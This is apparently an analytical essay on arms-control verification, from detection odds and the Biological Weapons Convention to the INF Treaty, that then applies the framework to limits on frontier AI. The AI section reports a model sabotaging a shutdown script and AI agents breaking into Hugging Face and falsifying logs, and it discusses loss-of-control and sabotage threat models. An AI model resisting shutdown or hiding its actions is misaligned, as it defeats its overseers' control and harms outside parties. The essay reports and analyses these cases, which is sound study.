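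## Allowing for cheating and for what inspection gives away

Bowie's first question covers the case where every government keeps the limits it signs. His second is what a party risks if someone cheats, again compared with having no agreement. In Daedalus, Bowie rejected the demand, common in 1960, that inspection be foolproof. He argued that this would rule out virtually every agreement, because no method that relies on human skill and judgement is infallible. The Soviet Union would certainly refuse the most thorough inspection possible, and the United States probably would too. He wanted inspection to work as deterrence does, by making a violation too risky to be worth attempting.

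### When evasion is a bad bet

Suppose a government is considering a secret violation. It would gain *G* if nobody found out and lose *L* if somebody did, and the chance of detection is *d*. Evasion pays only if

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*.

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, the expected gain from cheating equals the expected loss when *d* is 25%, since 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30. A government that expects inspectors to catch it one time in three does better by complying, even though they would miss most violations. In general, the break-even chance of detection is *G*/(*G* + *L*).

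Better inspectors raise *d*, but negotiators can also influence *G* and *L*. Bowie, like Noel-Baker, saw that limiting missiles and bombers makes a secret stockpile of bomb material worth less. As for *L*, he thought an exposed cheater might face a stronger coalition, a crash rearmament programme like the one that followed the outbreak of the Korean War, or even a preventive attack.

Inspectors have more chances to detect a slow violation. If they have a 10% chance of finding a secret factory each year, they have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of finding it within three years, which is just above the break-even point in the example.

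*L* also depends on whether the victims respond. Keith Payne, in his foreword for the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), complains, as Dodge does, that Washington is reluctant to act on violations. If a cheater expects a response only half the time, his expected loss when caught falls from 30 to 15, and the break-even chance of detection rises to 40%. A government with a reputation for ignoring violations therefore needs better inspectors to deter cheating.

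Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would need. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from a technical expert. Suppose there are 100 suspicious tremors a year, ten of them are tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three visits give a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven give 53%. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, the break-even point is 25% and three visits are just enough. If secret testing is worth 20 to the cheater, the break-even point rises to 40% and three are too few. Seismologists could estimate the number of tremors,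 but the number of visits needed also depends on the value of a secret test, which someone else had to judge.

The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to describe the domestic argument. A tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and considered any remaining chance of evasion reason enough to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how hard such a cavity would be to build and what the cheater would lose if caught. The muffling effect was real, but no one could determine from the physics how much risk to accept.

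### Finding out in time

The formula holds only if a cheater who is caught loses his gain. If inspectors find the weapons only after they are ready to use, he keeps the gain and also suffers the penalty. Evasion is then worthwhile whenever *G* > *dL*. With the original numbers, the break-even chance of detection rises from 25% to 33%. If *G* is 40 and *L* is 30, even certain detection will not deter him when it comes this late, whereas a 57% chance of detection would be enough if detection came early enough to deprive him of the gain.

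The victim needs time to respond. Let *T* be the number of months a cheater needs to gain a usable advantage, *D* the number before the others detect him, and *R* the number they need to restore the balance. They are safe from breakout if

*D* + *R* ≤ *T*.

If a secret missile programme takes 24 months (*T*), inspectors discover it after 10 and the victim needs 18 to catch up (*R*), the victim is exposed for four months. Faster inspection would shorten that period, but the parties could also agree to destroy factories as well as missiles, which lengthens *T*, or the victim could keep a production line ready, which shortens *R*. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, a study for the US Air Force, suggested that spare capacity for building missiles might matter as much as having missiles that could survive an attack.

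Bowie expected the victims of cheating to provide the remedy themselves. He also doubted that a tribunal should make the final decision on whether a party had cheated. A court may have to acquit when the evidence only raises suspicion, and the other parties may then start cheating in self-defence. He preferred to let a suspicious government take open countermeasures and offer to reverse them once the suspect proved its innocence, which the suspect can usually do more easily than inspectors can prove its guilt.

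A state can respond to cheating without ending the agreement. After the Korean armistice, the Communist side brought aircraft into North Korea in breach of its terms. The United States then suspended some of the restrictions on bringing new weapons into the South, and the armistice survived.

A government can also be in danger when nobody cheats. Averch imagined a Soviet Union that wanted superiority while the United States wanted only a stable balance. As new Soviet missiles came into service, Moscow would no longer need the old ones and could bargain them away under full inspection. The inspectors would truthfully report that the Soviets were complying, and Americans might relax while the new missiles were being deployed. Averch did not claim that such agreements are bad on balance. But his example shows that a good inspection report is evidence only about the weapons the agreement covers,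 so American officials would also have to watch what the Soviets were buying instead.

### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He complained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that nobody had reviewed the subject for more than fifteen years and that the policy's objectives had become unclear. He gave up the weapons even though the American programme had just come to fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology). Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but continued research on defence.

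Nixon said publicly that the effects of biological weapons were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable. The weapons were also of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. A disease takes days to spread and may drift back over the attacker's own troops, and the United States could threaten a nuclear response to any germ attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, also argued that because biological weapons are cheap, the richest nuclear power would teach poorer enemies how to threaten it if it showed that they worked. Nixon asked Kissinger to look into the question, and Kissinger then consulted Meselson when they ran into each other at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). The National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary.

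In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger passed the new policy on to the departments and ordered a yearly review of the remaining research. Nixon also decided to support a treaty drafted by Britain, which became the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. The convention forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

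The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat story plausible for years, until he led a team to the city in 1992 and traced the deaths to the plant. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain, and Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed.

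The convention did very badly on the formula. It had no inspectors, so *d* was low. *L* was also low, because no government left the treaty after Sverdlovsk. Detection also came late, since outsiders did not understand the programme's size until it had been running for most of two decades.

The treaty did not necessarily harm the United States. Nixon had renounced biological weapons more than two years before the United States signed it, so the treaty should be compared with a situation in which the United States had no such weapons and the Soviet Union had them anyway. By that standard, the United States gave up almost nothing by signing. The convention also called on every other country to give up a cheap way of hurting Americans.

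The treaty may have made things worse by encouraging Americans to stop worrying and by driving the Soviet programme deeper into hiding, so that American doctors knew less about which diseases to prepare for. Nuclear retaliation is also a poor answer to an outbreak that nobody can trace to an attacker. But the convention allowed Washington to monitor the Soviet Union and build up its own defences, so a critic needs to show that without the treaty it would have watched more closely or built up those defences sooner. On balance, the treaty probably helped the United States modestly, mainly because the United States had already decided that it did not need the weapons, whereas a country that relied on them to deter a rival could not have taken the same risk.

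In 2001, after years of talks, governments had a draft protocol that would have added monitoring. The Bush administration refused it that July. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, lists its reasons. Officials doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and they worried about the effect on American research into defences and on companies' confidential information. A fermenter can make beer, vaccine or a weapon, as Daley notes, and inspectors who want to know which will also see whatever else the plant makes. (He adds that disputes over export controls helped to sink the talks.)

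### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this problem explains most of the history of arms control. Arms races waste money, because if two rivals could foresee where a race would leave them, they could agree to that outcome and save the cost. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat. A government that wants to prove its honesty can let its rival inspect its weapons, and Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so seldom do.

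Their model has two states, A and B. B can arm in secret, and A can watch him. In each round, A can propose how to divide whatever they are disputing, or she can stop bargaining and either attack B or build up her own forces. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to pay for an attempt to arm, which may fail. Admitting inspectors makes A more likely to notice an attempt, but it may also show her where B is weak and so help her in a war.

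A deal has to pass two tests. First, B must prefer complying to cheating, which he does if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*).

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. An attempt lowers his payoff by *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, in which case he gets *W* instead of the *V* he would have if the deal collapsed. The left side is what he stands to lose. *S* is what the two states save by not racing or fighting, and A can use it to reward B for complying. The bracket is the chance that A discovers the cheating. A always discovers a successful attempt, and detects a failed one with probability *τ*. The factor *δ*, a little below 1, discounts the next round.

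The second test is that inspections must not teach A so much about B's weaknesses that she would rather exploit them than keep the deal. More precisely, what A could get by exploiting an exposed B, plus what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming, must not exceed the total value of what they are dividing.

Some invented numbers show how the tests can conflict. Let the total be 100 and *δ* be 0.99. Without a deal, the two states fight and destroy 10, leaving A with 50 and B with 40. If B armed first, it would get 70. Each attempt to arm lowers its payoff by 1 and succeeds one time in five. Without inspectors, A notices one failed attempt in ten. The table varies how much inspections help A and hurt B in a fight.

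| What A gains in a fight from each extra 10 points of detection | Lowest chance of detection that deters B | Highest chance B can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 100% |
| 1 | 46% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |

The two states can find a level of inspection that suits both in the first three rows but not in the last, even though a deal there would save them 10. The chance of detection needed to deter B rises down the table because A could do better in a fight and so wants more from the deal, which leaves less to reward B with for complying.

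Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except whether B is arming, however much B wants to cheat and however slowly A would respond. A would know about any cheating at once and could react exactly as it would have without a deal. In an appendix, they show that their main results hold when both states can arm.

The conclusion holds within the model, but it assumes that A's ability to respond does not fade. In practice, a government that signs a limit may close its factories and lose its engineers, which lengthens *R*. It might then be worse off than if it had not signed, even if it detected the cheating on the first day. Coe and Vaynman also leave out false alarms, though they note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain because an honest state might be punished anyway.

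### Iraq and the interwar conferences

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as a sign that he had something to hide. He did, but much of what he was hiding concerned his own safety. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspectors who searched his palaces thoroughly enough to satisfy Washington would have learned how to reach him. Captured recordings of his meetings show him and his officials discussing whether to agree to the inspectors' latest request, given the danger to the regime.

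Coe and Vaynman rely on work by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the view of some scholars that Saddam was bluffing to frighten Iran, and a good deal against it. Their account of Saddam's motive is convincing. Their claim that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war is less convincing, because a 1998 American law had made Saddam's removal a goal of policy, and a government that wanted him gone might not have accepted proof that he was disarmed.

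Between the world wars, the need for inspectors depended on what was being limited. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships without inspectors and did not need them, because a battleship takes years to build in a dockyard that spies and journalists can watch. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. But a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men in weeks, so France would accept limits on air forces and armies only with inspectors.

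Britain refused because its stocks of war material had run so low that the Admiralty thought them acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also promised to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that the promise would be worthless if French inspectors saw how low the stocks were. The Americans were similarly worried about what Japan would learn of their defences in the Philippines.

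British records therefore support the model well, but they do not show that France and Germany would otherwise have agreed on the size of their armies, since France wanted Germany to stay weaker and Germany did not. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Nobody knows how much of that spending better inspection could have saved.

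During the Cold War, both superpowers knew about the trade-off. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide weapons but would reveal more American secrets. For twenty years the two governments mostly avoided the problem by limiting weapons that each side could observe for itself. An American proposal for a freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then had improved enough to count missile silos.

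### The INF Treaty

Satellites could not reliably count missiles that travelled on trucks and moved at night. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had hundreds of mobile SS-20 missiles, and the United States was preparing to put its own missiles in Western Europe. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty served both strategies described earlier. It made a crisis less dangerous by removing American missiles that could reach Soviet command posts within minutes, and it required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

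Concerns about inspection nearly prevented an agreement. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and in any place connected with missiles. The Soviets refused. American officials then considered that Soviet inspectors in American factories might see stealth technology, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

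In the second round, the United States asked for permanent access to just one missile factory. American inspectors were stationed at the gates of a plant at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, which still made a permitted missile that resembled the SS-20, and Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Utah. The Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged that they would detect enough of them.

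Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to this improvement and to the Soviet leadership's discovery that its generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both probably helped. But Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and wanted an agreement far more than his predecessors had. A leader who wants a treaty is likely to see inspectors as less dangerous, so we can't tell from this case how much the sensor mattered by itself.

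The right to inspect expired in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty came into force. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful when considered separately. Russia said that the missile's range was only 480 kilometres and displayed its canister and launcher in January 2019, but a static display could not prove how far the missile could fly. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including launchers in Romania that it said could fire banned cruise missiles. NATO's governments agreed with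 the United States about the 9M729.

Russia lost little at first. The United States complained privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, and in 2017, when the missile was already in service, it restricted exports to two of the Russian companies involved. The United States had detected the violation before Russia deployed the missile, so its slow response mattered more than any failure of inspection. But *G* was not very large either, since Russia could already hit the same European targets with ship- and air-launched missiles, which the treaty did not limit.

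China was not a party to the treaty, and its missiles worried some American officials more than Russia's did. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China had joined it. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

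The violation alone was a weak reason to leave. The United States could have suspended only some of its obligations, following the example of the Korean armistice, or matched the 9M729 with permitted missiles at sea. Either response would have kept a legal ground for objecting if Russia built other banned missiles. China was a stronger reason, because the treaty barred the United States from basing intermediate-range missiles on land in Asia even if Russia complied. But the benefit came slowly, because the United States needed new launchers and an ally willing to host them, and it did not place one in the Philippines until April 2024. In November of that year, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon described it as intermediate-range, which the treaty would have banned. Russia might have built it anyway, as it had built the 9M729, but without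 the treaty it did not have to understate the missile's range, as it had when it claimed that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres.

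## Whether the same standard should govern limits on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of them, and people who want to limit their training or release have begun to use the language of arms control. Bowie's prediction that governments keep only the limits that serve them applies fairly well to AI. The value judgement that a limit is good only so far as it serves a state's security strategy is harder to apply. Part of the danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. An accident of that kind in an American laboratory could kill people in every country.

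### AI as a source of national power

Trump has said of the rivalry with China that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan tells the country to seize the commanding heights of science and technology, according to an essay in the American military affairs journal War on the Rocks (2026). In September Trump claimed that the US led China by at least a year and told reporters he did not want to open American work to a rival, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

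Governments that think this way will abandon a limit once they believe it is making them lose the race, so even campaigners who care about all of humanity have to look for limits that the United States and China would each keep.

AI may also affect the nuclear balance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what a state might do if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a state might learn to find submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that could stop retaliation. Submarines are the main deterrent to a first strike against silos, because they could still retaliate. A model that could locate them would threaten crisis stability more than a few hundred extra warheads would, so this use of AI is part of what nuclear strategists study.

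### Other uses and private owners

Limits on AI might deprive people of new medicines, which limits on battleships did not, because the same model has military and civilian uses. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, imagine a model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps to design a protein that evening. An inspector looking at the computers and the building would see no difference between these uses.

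Schelling and Halperin hoped that arms control would save money. A limit on AI would probably cost money, and Brennan's formula needs another term to allow for this. If *E* is the civilian benefit that a country gives up, measured on the same scale as the dangers, the agreement is worth having if

H₀ − H₁ > R + *E*.

The standard still works with this addition, but to apply it an official also has to decide how much economic growth or medical progress he would give up for a given reduction in danger.

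Another difference is that frontier AI is privately owned. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations, and that a company's decision about whether and how to release a model can affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. Hughes could offer to scrap American battleships in 1921 because his government had ordered them, whereas OpenAI developed GPT-6 Astra without an order from Trump and has customers and investors to satisfy.

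Governments can still control the companies. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026, in vague language, to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. Private ownership therefore mainly affects how a government carries out a limit. It also gives the national-strategy standard a use it did not have for missiles. Officials can apply the standard to a company's plans as well as to a treaty, because a release that is profitable for the company may be bad for the country.

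### When the weapon endangers its owner

Arms control writers in 1960 worried mostly about what an enemy would do, though Brennan counted war by accident among the dangers in H₀. Loss of control over AI belongs in H₀ too. There is now evidence that AI systems can act against instructions. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave several models tasks and then tried to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

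Palisade's test was contrived, and the break-in killed nobody. Neither shows that an AI system could kill everyone, or how likely that is. But the break-in harmed a real company that had no part in the exercise, so it affected others' interests as well as the operators'.

A danger of this kind changes the answer to Bowie's second question, about cheating. A secret missile endangers the other side, while a secret attempt to build superintelligence may also destroy the cheater. Let *q* be the chance that the cheater loses control, *G* what it gains if it does not, and *X* what it loses if it does. Even if nobody could detect the violation, cheating would pay only if

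(1 − *q*)*G* > *qX*.

This is the same as the earlier condition for evasion, except that the chance of losing control replaces the chance of detection. If *G* is 10 and *X* is 90, cheating is no longer worthwhile once *q* exceeds 10%.

But the cheater acts on its own estimate of *q*. A government that puts it at 20% expects to lose 10 by cheating (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90) and will comply without inspectors. One that puts it at 1% expects to gain 9. If a cautious government signs a treaty with an optimistic one, only the optimistic one is tempted to cheat, and the cautious one has to rely on verification to protect itself. The cautious government therefore has a selfish reason to show its rival good evidence of the danger, much as McNamara had a selfish reason to welcome Soviet missiles that could survive an attack.

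### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that racing for dominance endangers every state, but they rely on threats to prevent it. Suppose one country is close to superintelligence. It may dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control, so a rival that wants to survive has a reason to stop the project. The rival could secretly spoil the training or hit the data centres with cyberattacks or missiles. A government that expects this response will not try to build the system. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers because data centres are fairly easy to sabotage.

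This approach applies the national-strategy standard with little or no treaty. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build data centres far from cities, make those centres more transparent, and tell each other how they would escalate. These steps are arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a visible attack, whereas a government that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act before the harm occurs, while it is still guessing what the rival's computers are doing. Let *s* be the chance that the project is about to produce a decisive advantage or an uncontrollable system, *D* the damage if it does, and *C* the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. The government should attack if *sD* > *C*. If *D* is 100 and *C* is 20, it should attack once *s* passes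 20%. Two intelligence agencies looking at the same building might estimate *s* at 10% and 40%. A government relying on the second estimate would start a conflict, possibly over a model for designing drugs, while one relying on the first would do nothing.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that fear of a rival's rapid rise may tempt a state to act while it still can. This resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A government that expects sabotage may also hide or harden its data centres, which makes its rival more suspicious. Threats might hold back a reckless project, but they would work much better with agreed inspections, which would bring the two estimates of *s* closer.

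Sabotage also affects the baseline for judging an agreement. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the alternative is a race in which each country may attack the other's computers. An agreement that prevented those attacks would be worth more than one that only slowed a race without them. But a limit that both countries would have observed anyway, for fear of sabotage, adds little except reassurance.

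### The case that limits would favour China

Michaela Dodge, whose complaints about nuclear treaties resemble Gray's, wrote the essay on AI with Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that negotiators can count and cap. In their view AI is a general capability, and countries compete over what produces it, such as chips, factories, electricity and engineers. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the essay in which this argument appears.)

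They also think China wants AI arms control because the bargain would unfairly favour it. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. In July 2025, China's premier proposed a new international AI organisation. They point out that a few months later, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to spy on about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China the technology than negotiate over it.

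The espionage is weak evidence about whether China would keep a limit, since the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still observed the ABM Treaty for most of the years it was in force. The difference in law enforcement is a better argument, because a treaty that relied on each government to police its own companies honestly would put the United States at greater risk than China, as the Soviet germ-weapons programme suggests.

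Dodge and Hochberg's claim that nobody can put ceilings on computing power is hard to reconcile with their own policy. To deny chips to China, the United States and its allies have to know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg think that good controls could preserve the West's advantage for up to ten years. If officials can track chips well enough for that, they could also count them under a treaty. Checking a limit inside China would still be harder than policing sales from friendly countries, and the leaks that Dodge and Hochberg list in present controls are a reason not to assume that either is easy.

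The argument about catching up depends on what security means. If security is measured by the lead over China, a slowdown that narrows the lead harms the United States. Brennan preferred to measure it by a country's ability to guarantee its own survival, and by that standard the slowdown could make both countries safer. Dodge and Hochberg write that AI models are starting to act to protect themselves, and that any framework would have to treat the models as possible agents. Yet they conclude that America should go "as quickly as possible", even though a bigger lead over China does not protect Americans from a system that an American company has lost control of.

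They could reply that China will build the same systems whatever America does, so a slower America would face the danger later and from a worse position. This assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's, but some of their own evidence suggests that it does. They say that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, almost certainly trained its R1 model on the output of Western models, and that China uses access to the best American models to build its own. If so, slower American progress would slow China too. The strength of their argument depends on how much it would slow China, and they give no estimate.

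### Banning superintelligence

Other people think nobody should build superintelligence. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, urged Congress in late November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Wang, one of the three people who had proposed deterrence by sabotage the year before. Wang now found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people, but his request that researchers depart from the "default path" was much vaguer than a ban.

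An American law would not bind China, so a ban would need a treaty to protect anyone for long. Advocates can defend such a treaty on national self-interest alone. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and *q* in the cheating formula is close to 1. An American and a Chinese official who each cared only about their own country should then both want a ban. Noel-Baker argued for disarmament in the same way.

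That case weakens as *q* falls. Suppose a builder had a 95% chance of keeping control. With *G* at 10 and *X* at 90, a government would expect to gain 5 from building secretly, and might reasonably fear that its rival had made the same calculation. A ban could still leave both governments better off than a race, but it would need inspection strong enough to deter cheating. If researchers later learned to control such systems reliably, the selfish case for a permanent ban would disappear.

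A moral objection to building superintelligence is less sensitive to *q*. Nobody asked people in Peru or Kenya whether an American or Chinese company may risk their lives, and some opponents would reject even a 5% risk of killing them, whatever the builder gained. Like the humanitarian case against landmines, this objection is a good reason to reject large risks. But if people applied it to very small risks, it would also forbid many other activities, including biological research and nuclear power, which impose some risk on foreigners too.

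### American deaths and everyone's deaths

The estimated benefit of a limit on frontier AI depends heavily on whose lives are counted. Suppose a limit lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. The United States has about 340 million people and the world about 8.2 billion. The limit would then avoid 3.4 million expected deaths if only Americans are counted, and 82 million, about 24 times as many, if everyone is.

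The difference affects the verdict when a limit endangers the country that adopts it. Suppose the United States gives up part of its lead, and this raises the chance of a war by five percentage points. If that war would kill 300 million people, including 100 million Americans, expected deaths rise by 5 million in the United States and 15 million worldwide.

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Expected American deaths avoided | Expected deaths avoided worldwide | American count | Worldwide count |
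|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.34 million | 8.2 million | Reject | Reject |
| 1 percentage point | 3.4 million | 82 million | Reject | Accept |
| 2 percentage points | 6.8 million | 164 million | Accept | Accept |

Counting only American lives favours the limit once the cut exceeds about 1.5 points, while counting lives worldwide favours it at less than 0.2 points. Between those figures, an official who honestly applies the national-strategy standard will reject an agreement that would save far more lives than it would lose.

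The two counts lead to the same verdict more often when the harms of a limit are spread around the world. About 3 million Americans and 60 million people worldwide die each year. If a limit delayed treatments that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 0.3 million American deaths and 6 million worldwide. If the limit also cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, that would justify a delay of up to about 11 years on the American count and about 14 on the worldwide count.

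Self-interest is also enough to justify a limit whose cost is mainly money. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or somewhat more. At $10 million each, preventing 3.4 million expected deaths is worth $34 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. No official would spend that much on a guess, but an American who believes in the one-point cut could accept a very expensive limit without caring about foreigners.

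With reciprocity, self-interest can justify more restraint, even if neither government values the other's citizens. Suppose that restraint by either the United States or China cuts the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, and that American restraint also causes 2.5 million expected American deaths. If the United States acted alone, it would save only 1.7 million of its own people, so it should refuse. If China restrained itself in return, the United States would save 3.4 million and should accept. China, with 1.4 billion people, would save about 14 million of its own.

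But the two governments together would count only about 17 million of the 82 million deaths avoided, because the rest would have happened in countries outside the agreement. An official's duty as a trustee for her own citizens does not excuse ignoring those deaths. A government whose companies might kill everyone is endangering foreigners, which is harder to justify than failing to help them. About 96% of the people exposed to an American accident live in other countries.

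In the worldwide count, each tenth of a percentage point in the chance of such a catastrophe represents 8.2 million lives, so anyone who persuades officials to accept a small, unsupported estimate can justify almost any sacrifice. Nobody has measured that chance or how any limit would affect it. The American count depends on the same unknowns, but its smaller totals make it harder to abuse. Neither count includes people not yet born, and including them would strengthen the case for limits.

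A sensible rule would be to use Bowie's questions to find the limits that each government would keep, and then choose among them by the worldwide count. This lets a government put its citizens' survival first while still giving weight to other people's deaths. The rule does not tell a government what to do when every limit that would protect the rest of the world fails that government's own test. In that case, the trustee argument conflicts with the duty not to endanger others, and arithmetic cannot settle which should prevail.

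### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries discuss AI and notify each other of dangerous incidents. Trump and Xi agreed. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version, in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "AI", because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology.

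Neither government said which incidents the channel would cover or what each would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

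The essay in War on the Rocks classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they do not restrain AI development or alter the balance of power, and they have no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's behaviour. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also described the dialogue as confidence-building. These analysts use "arms control" more narrowly than Schelling and Halperin, who would have included a hotline between enemies if it reduced the risk of war. Under either definition, the September agreement does not limit which AI systems the two countries can train.

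The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A similar channel for AI incidents could help if a runaway American AI agent damaged a Chinese power station and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was under attack. On Bowie's first question, both countries would gain. On his second, neither would lose much if the other failed to report an incident, because it would have heard nothing without the agreement either. The main risk is that a government might pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the country receiving a warning would still need its own evidence.

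Before leaving for China in November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing good practice could do more than the incident channel to reduce loss of control, since a company that tests a model well may discover a problem before it causes an incident. It could also help an optimistic government revise its estimate of *q*. But detailed tests can reveal what a model can do, and a government that wants to protect its lead will hesitate to share them.

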